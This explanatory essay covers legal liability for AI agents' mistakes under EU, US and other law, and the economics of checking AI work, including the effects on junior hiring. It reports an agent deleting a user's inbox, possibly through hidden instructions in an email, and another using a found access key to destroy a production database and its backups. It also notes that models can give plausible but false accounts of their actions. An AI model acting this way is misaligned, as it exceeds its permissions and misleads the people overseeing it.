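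In 2026, Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm also held a medical practice liable for false statements by its website chatbot and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). In Australia, the Federal Court held the hotel site Trivago liable for conduct that included its ranking algorithm and ordered it to pay A$44.7 million in penalties, according to the law firm Astris Law.

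The Canadian and German cases concerned what software told people. There is less law on agents that take actions. In March 2026 an American court ordered Perplexity, an AI company, to stop its shopping agent from logging in to users' Amazon accounts. The users had given permission, but the court found this insufficient without Amazon's permission (PYMNTS). In August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit set the order aside and sent the case back. It left open whether the users might be liable under the law against computer intrusion, according to Enterprise DNA (2026).

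Another American case involves Workday, whose software screens job applicants. In July 2024 a Californian court let the case proceed on the theory that both Workday and the employers using its software could be directly liable for discrimination. In May 2025 the court approved the case as a nationwide collective action. The Perplexity and Workday rulings do not settle who pays when an agent does damage that nobody approved.

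Customers may also sue the company that built the agent. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects some to argue that an agent is defectively designed if it doesn't require human approval for high-stakes actions. Courts would probably ask whether a safer design was feasible. The builder could cite Anthropic's test as evidence that approval prompts do little good, but the customer could then ask why the builder hadn't used a hard limit instead.

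### The deleted inbox

A court has to know what happened before it can blame anyone. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li's article for the Casualty Actuarial Society, describes how an agent called OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs. The agent acted on its own, and the deletion was immediate and irreversible. Li writes that it was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why, because the records were sparse and such agents don't always behave the same way twice.

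In a case like this, the user may have given a careless instruction, the agent's software may have dropped part of a good one, or the model may have misunderstood it. An email in the inbox may even have contained hidden instructions from a stranger. Each explanation would put a different party at fault. Running the agent again might not reveal the cause, because it could leave the inbox alone the second time. Without a record of what the model received and returned, the user may be unable to prove who was at fault, and would then have to bear the loss herself.

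Companies will use the same gaps against each other. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a business that blames the developer for an agent's mistake, while the developer replies that the business set the agent up wrongly or gave it too much access.

Better records narrow the dispute over who should pay, even if they don't settle it. Wilk Auslander's *Nine Seconds* describes an agent that ran into a routine obstacle on April 24, 2026, found an access key in a configuration file, and used it to delete a company's production database and all the backups in nine seconds. Because those steps are known, a court could ask who left the key there and why one key could delete the backups. A log is better evidence of such steps than the agent's own explanation, because a model can give a plausible but false account of what it did.

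### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software. The customer has to prove that the product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. The directive covers products that companies put on the EU market or into service after 8 December 2026.

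If the heater customer lives in the EU, she can claim for the house but not for the $80 refund. The directive covers injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of non-professional data. It doesn't cover financial loss alone, and companies can't claim under it.

| Company | When it could be liable for the fire under the directive |
|---|---|
| Retailer | If it developed the agent for its own use, presents itself as the manufacturer, or substantially modified the agent |
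| Software company | If it built the agent and the agent was defective |
| Model supplier | If the model was a defective component that made the agent defective |

A retailer that only uses another company's agent is outside these rules, although the person harmed can still sue it for negligence. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer. If the software company and the model supplier are both liable, the person harmed can demand the full $1 million from either, and the two companies must then divide the cost between themselves. Neither can use a contract term to limit what it owes the person harmed.

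The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. Once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If a defect exists and typically causes this kind of damage, the court presumes that it caused the damage in this case. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

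The disclosure rule may give companies less reason to keep records than it seems to, because it applies to evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and a company that never kept a log has none to hand over. The customer would then have to rely on the other presumptions, though a company without records would also find those hard to rebut.

Yue's case shows another gap. The directive covers the destruction of personal data, so a European whose private inbox was deleted might have a claim. But OpenClaw is open-source, and the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

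Each member state must pass its own law to implement the directive. The law firm Covington (2025), in a survey updated on 17 August 2026, found that Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so and that eight other countries had published bills. Most countries in the survey are keeping a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific knowledge of the time, but Finland's bill omits it. An AI supplier might try this defence for a failure too rare to show up in any practical test. The customer could reply that everyone knows language models make mistakes.

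### Oversight and logs under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties whether or not anyone has suffered harm. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that rejects job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but one that decides refunds probably wouldn't.

Under the EU AI Act, providers must design a high-risk system so that it records events automatically and the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Providers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, though awareness alone may not make them catch more errors. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months.

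None of these duties apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028 (Data Protection Report, 2026). Once the duties apply, a missing log may also matter in product liability cases, because courts presume a defect when a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm in question.

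### What suppliers promise

The retailer may hope to recover the $1 million from its supplier. Goryachev (2026), in *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?*, cites an insurance industry report that found standard supplier contracts cap damages at 12 months of fees. If the retailer pays $0.10 per decision, its annual fees, and therefore the cap, come to $1.2 million. One fire would use up most of that, and ordinary errors cost $6 million a year, five times the cap. Astris Law warns that suppliers' terms usually put the risk of the agent's outputs on the business using it, so the supplier may owe nothing even for losses below the cap. Those terms don't bind the retailer's customers.

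Some suppliers charge only for successful outcomes, but this can leave them bearing very little of the loss from an error. Suppose a supplier charges a retailer $0.20 per successful decision, and each error costs the retailer $50. The supplier forgoes its $0.20 only when someone notices the error. If the retailer's staff read 0.3% of decisions and notice 80% of the errors in them, the supplier loses an average of about a twentieth of a cent per error.

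The definition of success matters more than the price. If success means that the customer stopped writing, the supplier earns its fee even when the agent overpays her, or wrongly refuses her and she gives up.

A contract could instead make the supplier pay $50 for every error, with the number of errors estimated from a random sample. At a 1% error rate, the supplier would owe $500,000 a month, more than twice its revenue of about $200,000. Even before counting the cost of running the agents, it would need an error rate below 0.4% to break even. A supplier that offers this guarantee without a low cap on payments probably has very reliable agents or hasn't calculated how much it could owe.

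### When a customer's own agent spends the money

Banks are trying to settle who pays through their customer terms. Since 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo has treated instructions from a customer's AI agent as "initiated and authorized directly by you", according to *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026). JPMorgan has gone further by blocking outside agents from customers' accounts (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026) points out that several large American banks tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants. California is now examining whether such terms unfairly shift losses to customers, according to *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026).

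In the United States, Regulation E limits consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers from their bank accounts. But if a customer gives someone her login, that person's transfers generally count as authorised until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) describes this as turning a shared password into a transfer of liability. Consumers can't sign away their rights under the rule, so the banks' new terms matter most where the rule is unclear.

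It is unclear who pays when an AI agent makes a transfer the customer didn't want. The rule refers to transfers by another "person", which an agent is not. A court might treat the agent as the customer's tool, so that she made the transfer herself, or treat the company running it as the person she authorised. Either way, she would probably bear the loss from an honest mistake. If a fraudster took over the agent with a hidden instruction, she would have a better argument against bearing the loss, because she never authorised the fraudster. Lawyers expect such disputes to reach the courts, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

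Credit cards help only a little more. US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, but an agent she told to buy a heater is authorised to shop, even if it picks the wrong one. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard also let customers dispute a charge through their bank, which can take the money back from the shop. The usual grounds include fraud, goods that never arrived and goods that don't match their description. None of these applies if the shop sent what the agent ordered.

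She may still be able to return the heater. EU consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, which leaves the shop with much of the cost of an agent's mistake. Outside the EU, whether she can return it may depend on the shop's policy.

### Should deployers be strictly liable?

The EU's strict liability rules apply mainly to manufacturers, not to the businesses that deploy their agents. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, and one compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people hold the manufacturer liable. A centre-right member replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s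 centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). However, the Act doesn't itself provide compensation for people whose property is damaged.

The main argument for making deployers strictly liable is that they control the checking. The retailer decides which requests its agents handle, how many decisions staff read and how long to keep the logs, while the customer can't see or influence any of this. Under negligence, she also has to prove carelessness from records that the retailer may not have kept. The European Union (2024) argues in its reasons for the new directive that only liability without fault can fairly divide the risks of modern technology. That argument is about manufacturers, but much of it applies to a business whose agents make a million decisions a month.

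One objection is that the retailer can't fix the model. It can change suppliers or demand better terms, but if the supplier's liability is capped at $1.2 million, the retailer still bears most of the cost of repeated failures that it can only work around. A small shop might go bankrupt after one fire, and the customer would then recover little under strict liability unless the shop had insurance.

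Strict liability for agents alone could also lead organisations to keep using less safe methods. Suppose human clerks cause two severe failures per million decisions, one of which a court would call negligent, and agents cause 1.5. Each failure does $1 million of harm. If the retailer must pay for every failure by its agents but only for negligent ones by its clerks, the clerks cost it $1 million per million decisions and the agents $1.5 million. It would have a reason to keep the clerks, although they do more harm. Applying strict liability to both would avoid this, but would change the law far beyond AI.

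Whether strict liability makes sense depends largely on the size of the harm. The case for it seems fairly strong for injuries and house fires, because victims will sue and fault is hard to prove. Hardly any customers will sue over a $50 refund, even if they don't have to prove fault, and a quick appeal to a person would help them more.

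## How do firms and labour markets change when checking costs more than doing?

The retailer might pay $0.10 for an agent's refund decision, but checking it costs $5. If checking also comes to cost more than doing in legal drafting, software and financial analysis, firms may change whom they hire and what they sell. Catalini and colleagues model an economy in which machines can do far more work than people can check.

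### Two tests for each task

In the model, a firm automates a task if a machine can do it for less than a person's wage. The machine's cost is i/K, where i measures how hard the task is to automate and K combines computing power with the knowledge the machine can draw on. As K grows, machines eventually become cheaper than people at every task.

The firm checks the work if a check costs less than B, the most it is willing to spend. The cost of a check is

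w × t / S

Here w is the checker's wage, t is the time before the true result appears, and S is the checker's experience. A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, while an investor in start-ups may wait years. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait as a cost because the checker stays responsible until the result appears. Experience lowers the cost because experts can often predict the result without waiting for it.

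Together, the tests give four kinds of work.

| | The firm can afford to check | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| A machine is cheaper than a person | Matching bank payments to approved refunds | Pricing houses to buy and resell |
| A person is cheaper than a machine | Mending a torn jacket | Choosing which start-ups to fund |

The most worrying work is cheap for machines to do but too expensive for anyone to check. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Runaway Risk Zone". They cite Zillow, an American property company that used an algorithm to price the houses it bought. The algorithm systematically overvalued houses as the market shifted, and Zillow's house-buying business collapsed in 2021. Zillow could be sure of a house's value only after reselling it, and by then it could have bought many more at the wrong price.

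The retailer's average refund also belongs in this zone, since reading one costs $5 and saves $0.40 in ordinary errors. But the retailer can budget for a $50 error. The model makes some harmless work look dangerous because it measures risk by the amount of unchecked work rather than the cost of the errors.

### Which claims follow from the model?

Firms that maximise profit check too little when other people bear part of the harm. Reading a refund decision costs the retailer $5. Reading a high-stakes decision prevents an average of $400 of harm, so the retailer will keep doing it as long as it bears more than 1.25% of that harm. Reading a flagged decision prevents only about $19, so the retailer will stop if it bears less than about 26%. Catalini and colleagues add that one firm's checks produce tools and knowledge that help its competitors, a benefit the firm has no reason to pay for.

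They also argue that automating junior work removes the training of future checkers, which they call the "missing junior loop". Lawyers and programmers have traditionally become experts by doing routine work first. The model treats experience as a stock that practice builds up and time wears away:

yearly change in experience = routine work + simulated practice − d × experience

where d is the share of experience that disappears each year, for example because people forget or retire. Suppose a department's juniors do ten person-years of routine work a year, and d is 10%. Experience settles at 100 person-years, where gains and losses balance. If agents take over 80% of the routine work, experience eventually falls to 20 person-years. The fall is slow, with 69 left after five years and 49 after ten. By then each check costs about twice as much. Eight person-years of simulated practice a year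 would prevent the fall.

This result assumes that people do less routine work as machines become able to do it, and that only simulated practice can replace that work as training. The formula leaves out what people learn by checking the agents, although a junior who spends a year reading refund decisions would presumably learn from them.

The calculation also holds wages fixed. In an extension of the model, Catalini and colleagues let experts' pay rise faster than their experience, so an experienced checker costs more per check than a novice. Losing experience would then make checks cheaper, unless the shortage of experienced checkers pushed up everyone's pay. This is the opposite of the main result.

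The claim that AI checkers create false confidence is mostly an assumption. When AI does the checking, the model multiplies the rate at which agents drift from what people want by a number far above 1, to represent mistakes that the agent and checker share. Studies of AI judges do find shared mistakes, but they don't estimate the size of this multiplier.

Catalini and colleagues predict, without a full model, that value will move to whoever can guarantee results. Once anyone can buy the work for little more than the cost of computing, they expect customers to pay for the assurance that it is right. A firm can sell that assurance profitably only if it has enough money to cover failures and good enough records to check cheaply. They therefore expect the best checkers to gather in a few large firms. Catalini calls the business of selling this assurance "liability as a service" in Murray's *Seeing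 real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, an article for MIT's business school.

### Are firms hiring fewer juniors?

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month in a fixed set of firms. It compares occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do or help with. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

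The details fit the theory fairly well. The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, and the declines are concentrated where people use AI to replace tasks rather than assist with them. Employment has risen among experienced workers in jobs that depend on knowledge gained through practice. But if experienced checkers had become scarce, their pay would probably have risen, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that firms have mostly adjusted employment rather than base pay. The paper notes that base pay excludes bonuses and shares, so it could miss some of the change.

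They also say that they have not shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. Another possible cause is remote work. *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) describes research suggesting that remote work weakens employers' incentive to hire young people. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the American gap remains after Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for remote work.

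Hiring in France shows a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, a study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) gives a 28% fall in junior hiring in office jobs. That figure measures hiring, so it can't be compared with the American 19%, which measures employment.

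In France, fewer people also left permanent jobs, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. Firms may be keeping their staff and recruiting fewer beginners. The French Treasury warns that some employers blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons.

The Canadian evidence is less favourable to the theory. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not AI could do much of the work. Growth was weaker among people under 30. In coding jobs, employment grew among workers aged 30 to 49 but stagnated among younger workers, according to a summary by Redim, a website for people planning to move to Canada.

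A later Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026). In *The Weakest Link*, Royer and Tapp (2026) found that the weakness in the youth job market was concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate had passed 20% by mid-2026. Few teenagers would have been drafting contracts or writing software, so AI is a poor explanation for most of that weakness.

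In all three countries, young people's difficulties come mainly from weak hiring rather than dismissals. Royer and Tapp attribute more than 89% of the recent rise in Canadian youth unemployment to weak hiring. AI could produce this pattern, but so could an ordinary slowdown, because firms unsure about the future usually stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone. The American and French comparisons between occupations are better evidence for AI's role, and they suggest AI is probably reducing junior hiring somewhat in the jobs it can do.

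None of these studies measures expertise. In the example above, the department still has 69% of its experience after five years, so a shortage of checkers would barely be visible yet. Catalini and colleagues cite Beane's 2019 study of robotic surgery, in which automation left trainees with so little practice that some had to learn essential skills outside their official training. This is evidence that the mechanism exists, but robotic surgery is very different from office work with an AI agent.

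### Is checking already the bottleneck?

The most direct evidence is Faros AI's data on software developers, in which completed tasks rose 34% while median review time rose more than fivefold. When reviewers are already busy, extra work queues up, so review time can grow much faster than the number of tasks.

In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time a change spends in review, including waiting, is the length of one review divided by the share of the reviewer's time that is free. If a review takes ten minutes and the reviewer is busy 70% of the time, a change spends an average of 33 minutes in review. If 34% more changes arrive and each review still takes ten minutes, the reviewer is busy 94% of the time and the average rises to about 2 hours 40 minutes, almost five times as long.

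Skipping a few reviews then becomes very tempting. If one change in ten goes through without review, the average for the others falls to about 64 minutes. In the Faros AI data, merges without review also rose, but completed tasks rose slightly more, so the share of work that skipped review may not have grown. The figures are therefore only weak evidence that firms have started to abandon checks, though they are good evidence of longer queues.

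Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). If each of those changes took as much of people's time as before, removing people from the other 12% would let the same staff produce only 14% more. AI presumably also reduces the time people spend on these changes, but the 88% figure doesn't show by how much, or how carefully anyone reviewed the code.

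In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, 2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey calls the time people spend checking AI's work a "verification tax". He contrasts a study in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support staff by about 14%, with the largest gains among novices, with a trial in which experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19% longer with AI. The programmers were slower largely because they spent time writing instructions, waiting, and reviewing and correcting the results. The trial used AI tools from early 2025, so the 19% figure is probably out of date, but AI may well still help more with standard work than with work that is hard to judge.

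### How firms rearrange the work

Catalini and colleagues expect firms to be organised like a sandwich, with agents doing the work between two human roles. A person decides what the agents should achieve, and an expert checks the result and takes responsibility for it. The engineer at Nuro who runs three or four coding sessions in parallel already works somewhat like this, filling both human roles himself. Catalini and colleagues also expect managers who mainly coordinate other people to lose their jobs.

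Firms that adopt AI seem to be relying more on senior staff. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum studied 62 million workers at 285,000 firms, and counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for people to integrate AI. AI World reports that junior hiring at those firms slowed sharply from early 2023 while senior employment kept growing. The study doesn't show how much of their time senior staff spend reviewing.

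Senior reviewers are worth their higher pay only on some decisions. Suppose the retailer can hire experts who cost $10 per decision and catch 90% of errors, instead of staff who cost $5 and catch 70%. On a high-stakes decision, with an average potential loss of $500, the expert prevents another $100 of harm for the extra $5. On a flagged refund, the expert prevents only another $4.80, which is less than the extra cost. The retailer should therefore give its experts the high-stakes decisions and leave ordinary refunds to cheaper reviewers.

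Firms can also have people approve plans instead of steps, as Claude Code allows. But a person who approved the plan may never see a harmful step that the plan didn't mention.

Organisations can also design work to be easy to check, as OpenAI did by publishing Lean code with many of its mathematics manuscripts. Most businesses cannot prove their results, but they can usually make the evidence easier to find. The retailer's agents could mark the tear on the photograph and attach the refund rule they applied. If that cut a review from ten minutes to four, the cost would fall from $5 to $2 and the same staff could review 7,500 decisions a month. With an 80% catch rate, a review would then be worth its cost for any decision with more than a 5% chance of being wrong, instead of 12.5%. The gain would disappear if reviewers looked only at what the agent had marked.

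The retailer could instead change the service by requiring customers to send back a torn jacket before getting a refund. A warehouse worker could then look at the tear, and nobody would have to judge a photograph. This would make fraud harder but annoy honest customers.

An organisation that keeps its old review process can miss errors made by AI. In spring 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency court motion containing citations that AI had invented. The firm's own review missed them, and the opposing lawyers found them. Frey notes that a federal judge in Texas now requires lawyers to certify that they have verified any AI-drafted text with traditional legal research. This makes clear who is responsible but doesn't make checking any quicker.

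Catalini and colleagues advise firms to expand automation only as fast as they can check it. They propose setting a ceiling on harmful unchecked output and calculating from it how much work agents may do. If the retailer tolerated 5,000 unread errors a month, had a 1% error rate and read 0.3% of decisions, its agents could decide only about 500,000 requests a month. Reducing the error rate would raise that limit more effectively than reading more decisions, because doubling the number read would raise it by only about 0.3%.

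### Objections to the theory

Checking is also becoming cheaper, as Catalini and colleagues acknowledge. In their model, the cost of an AI check falls towards zero as computing power grows, so their pessimism depends on AI checkers being much worse than people. In Anthropic's test, the automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. An AI checker may share the mistakes of the AI it checks, which is a good reason not to trust it completely, but it can still be better than a careless human reviewer.

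Experts also make future checks cheaper as they work, because each correction they make becomes data that can train a machine to replace them. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse". The retailer benefits from it, since its staff produce 3,000 verdicts a month that it can use to improve its automated checker.

The core model also leaves out sampling. It treats each kind of work as either checked or not, and Catalini and colleagues describe sampling as a form of rationing that firms use when they can't check everything. But the precision of a random sample hardly depends on the total number of decisions, so checking for ordinary errors doesn't have to grow in proportion to the agents' output. Catalini and colleagues have a much stronger argument for rare, severe failures, which a random sample will usually miss.

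Work that is hard to check may also be hard to automate. Catalini and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects modest gains from AI partly because many tasks have no objective measure of success for a machine to learn from. If he is right, there is less cheap, uncheckable work than the model implies. Catalini and colleagues reply that such tasks are "dangerously easy to fake". An agent can write a convincing business strategy by imitating thousands of others, and the firm may not find out for years that it is bad. This seems the most important disagreement about the theory, and who is right depends on how often firms will accept work because it looks good.

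Competition may reward reliability without help from the law. A shop whose agents often refuse valid refunds will lose customers, and a supplier with a good record can charge more. In some fields, other people also have a reason to look for mistakes, as Sullivan & Cromwell's opponents did. Reputation works poorly when failures are rare, slow to appear or hard for customers to trace, or when the harm falls on outsiders. Catalini and colleagues warn that careful suppliers may then lose business to cheaper ones, because buyers can't tell the difference.

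Firms have long depended on experts whose work they can't check. A hospital manager can't judge a surgeon's technique, and a small company can't tell whether its tax adviser has missed something. They rely on qualifications, reputation and the expert's fear of being sued, and this works tolerably well. Firms could come to trust AI agents in a similar way, based on long records of good results. But a model can repeat the same mistake for thousands of firms before anyone notices, whereas a surgeon performs only a few operations a day. A model also has no career to lose, and an update can replace the version that produced the good record.
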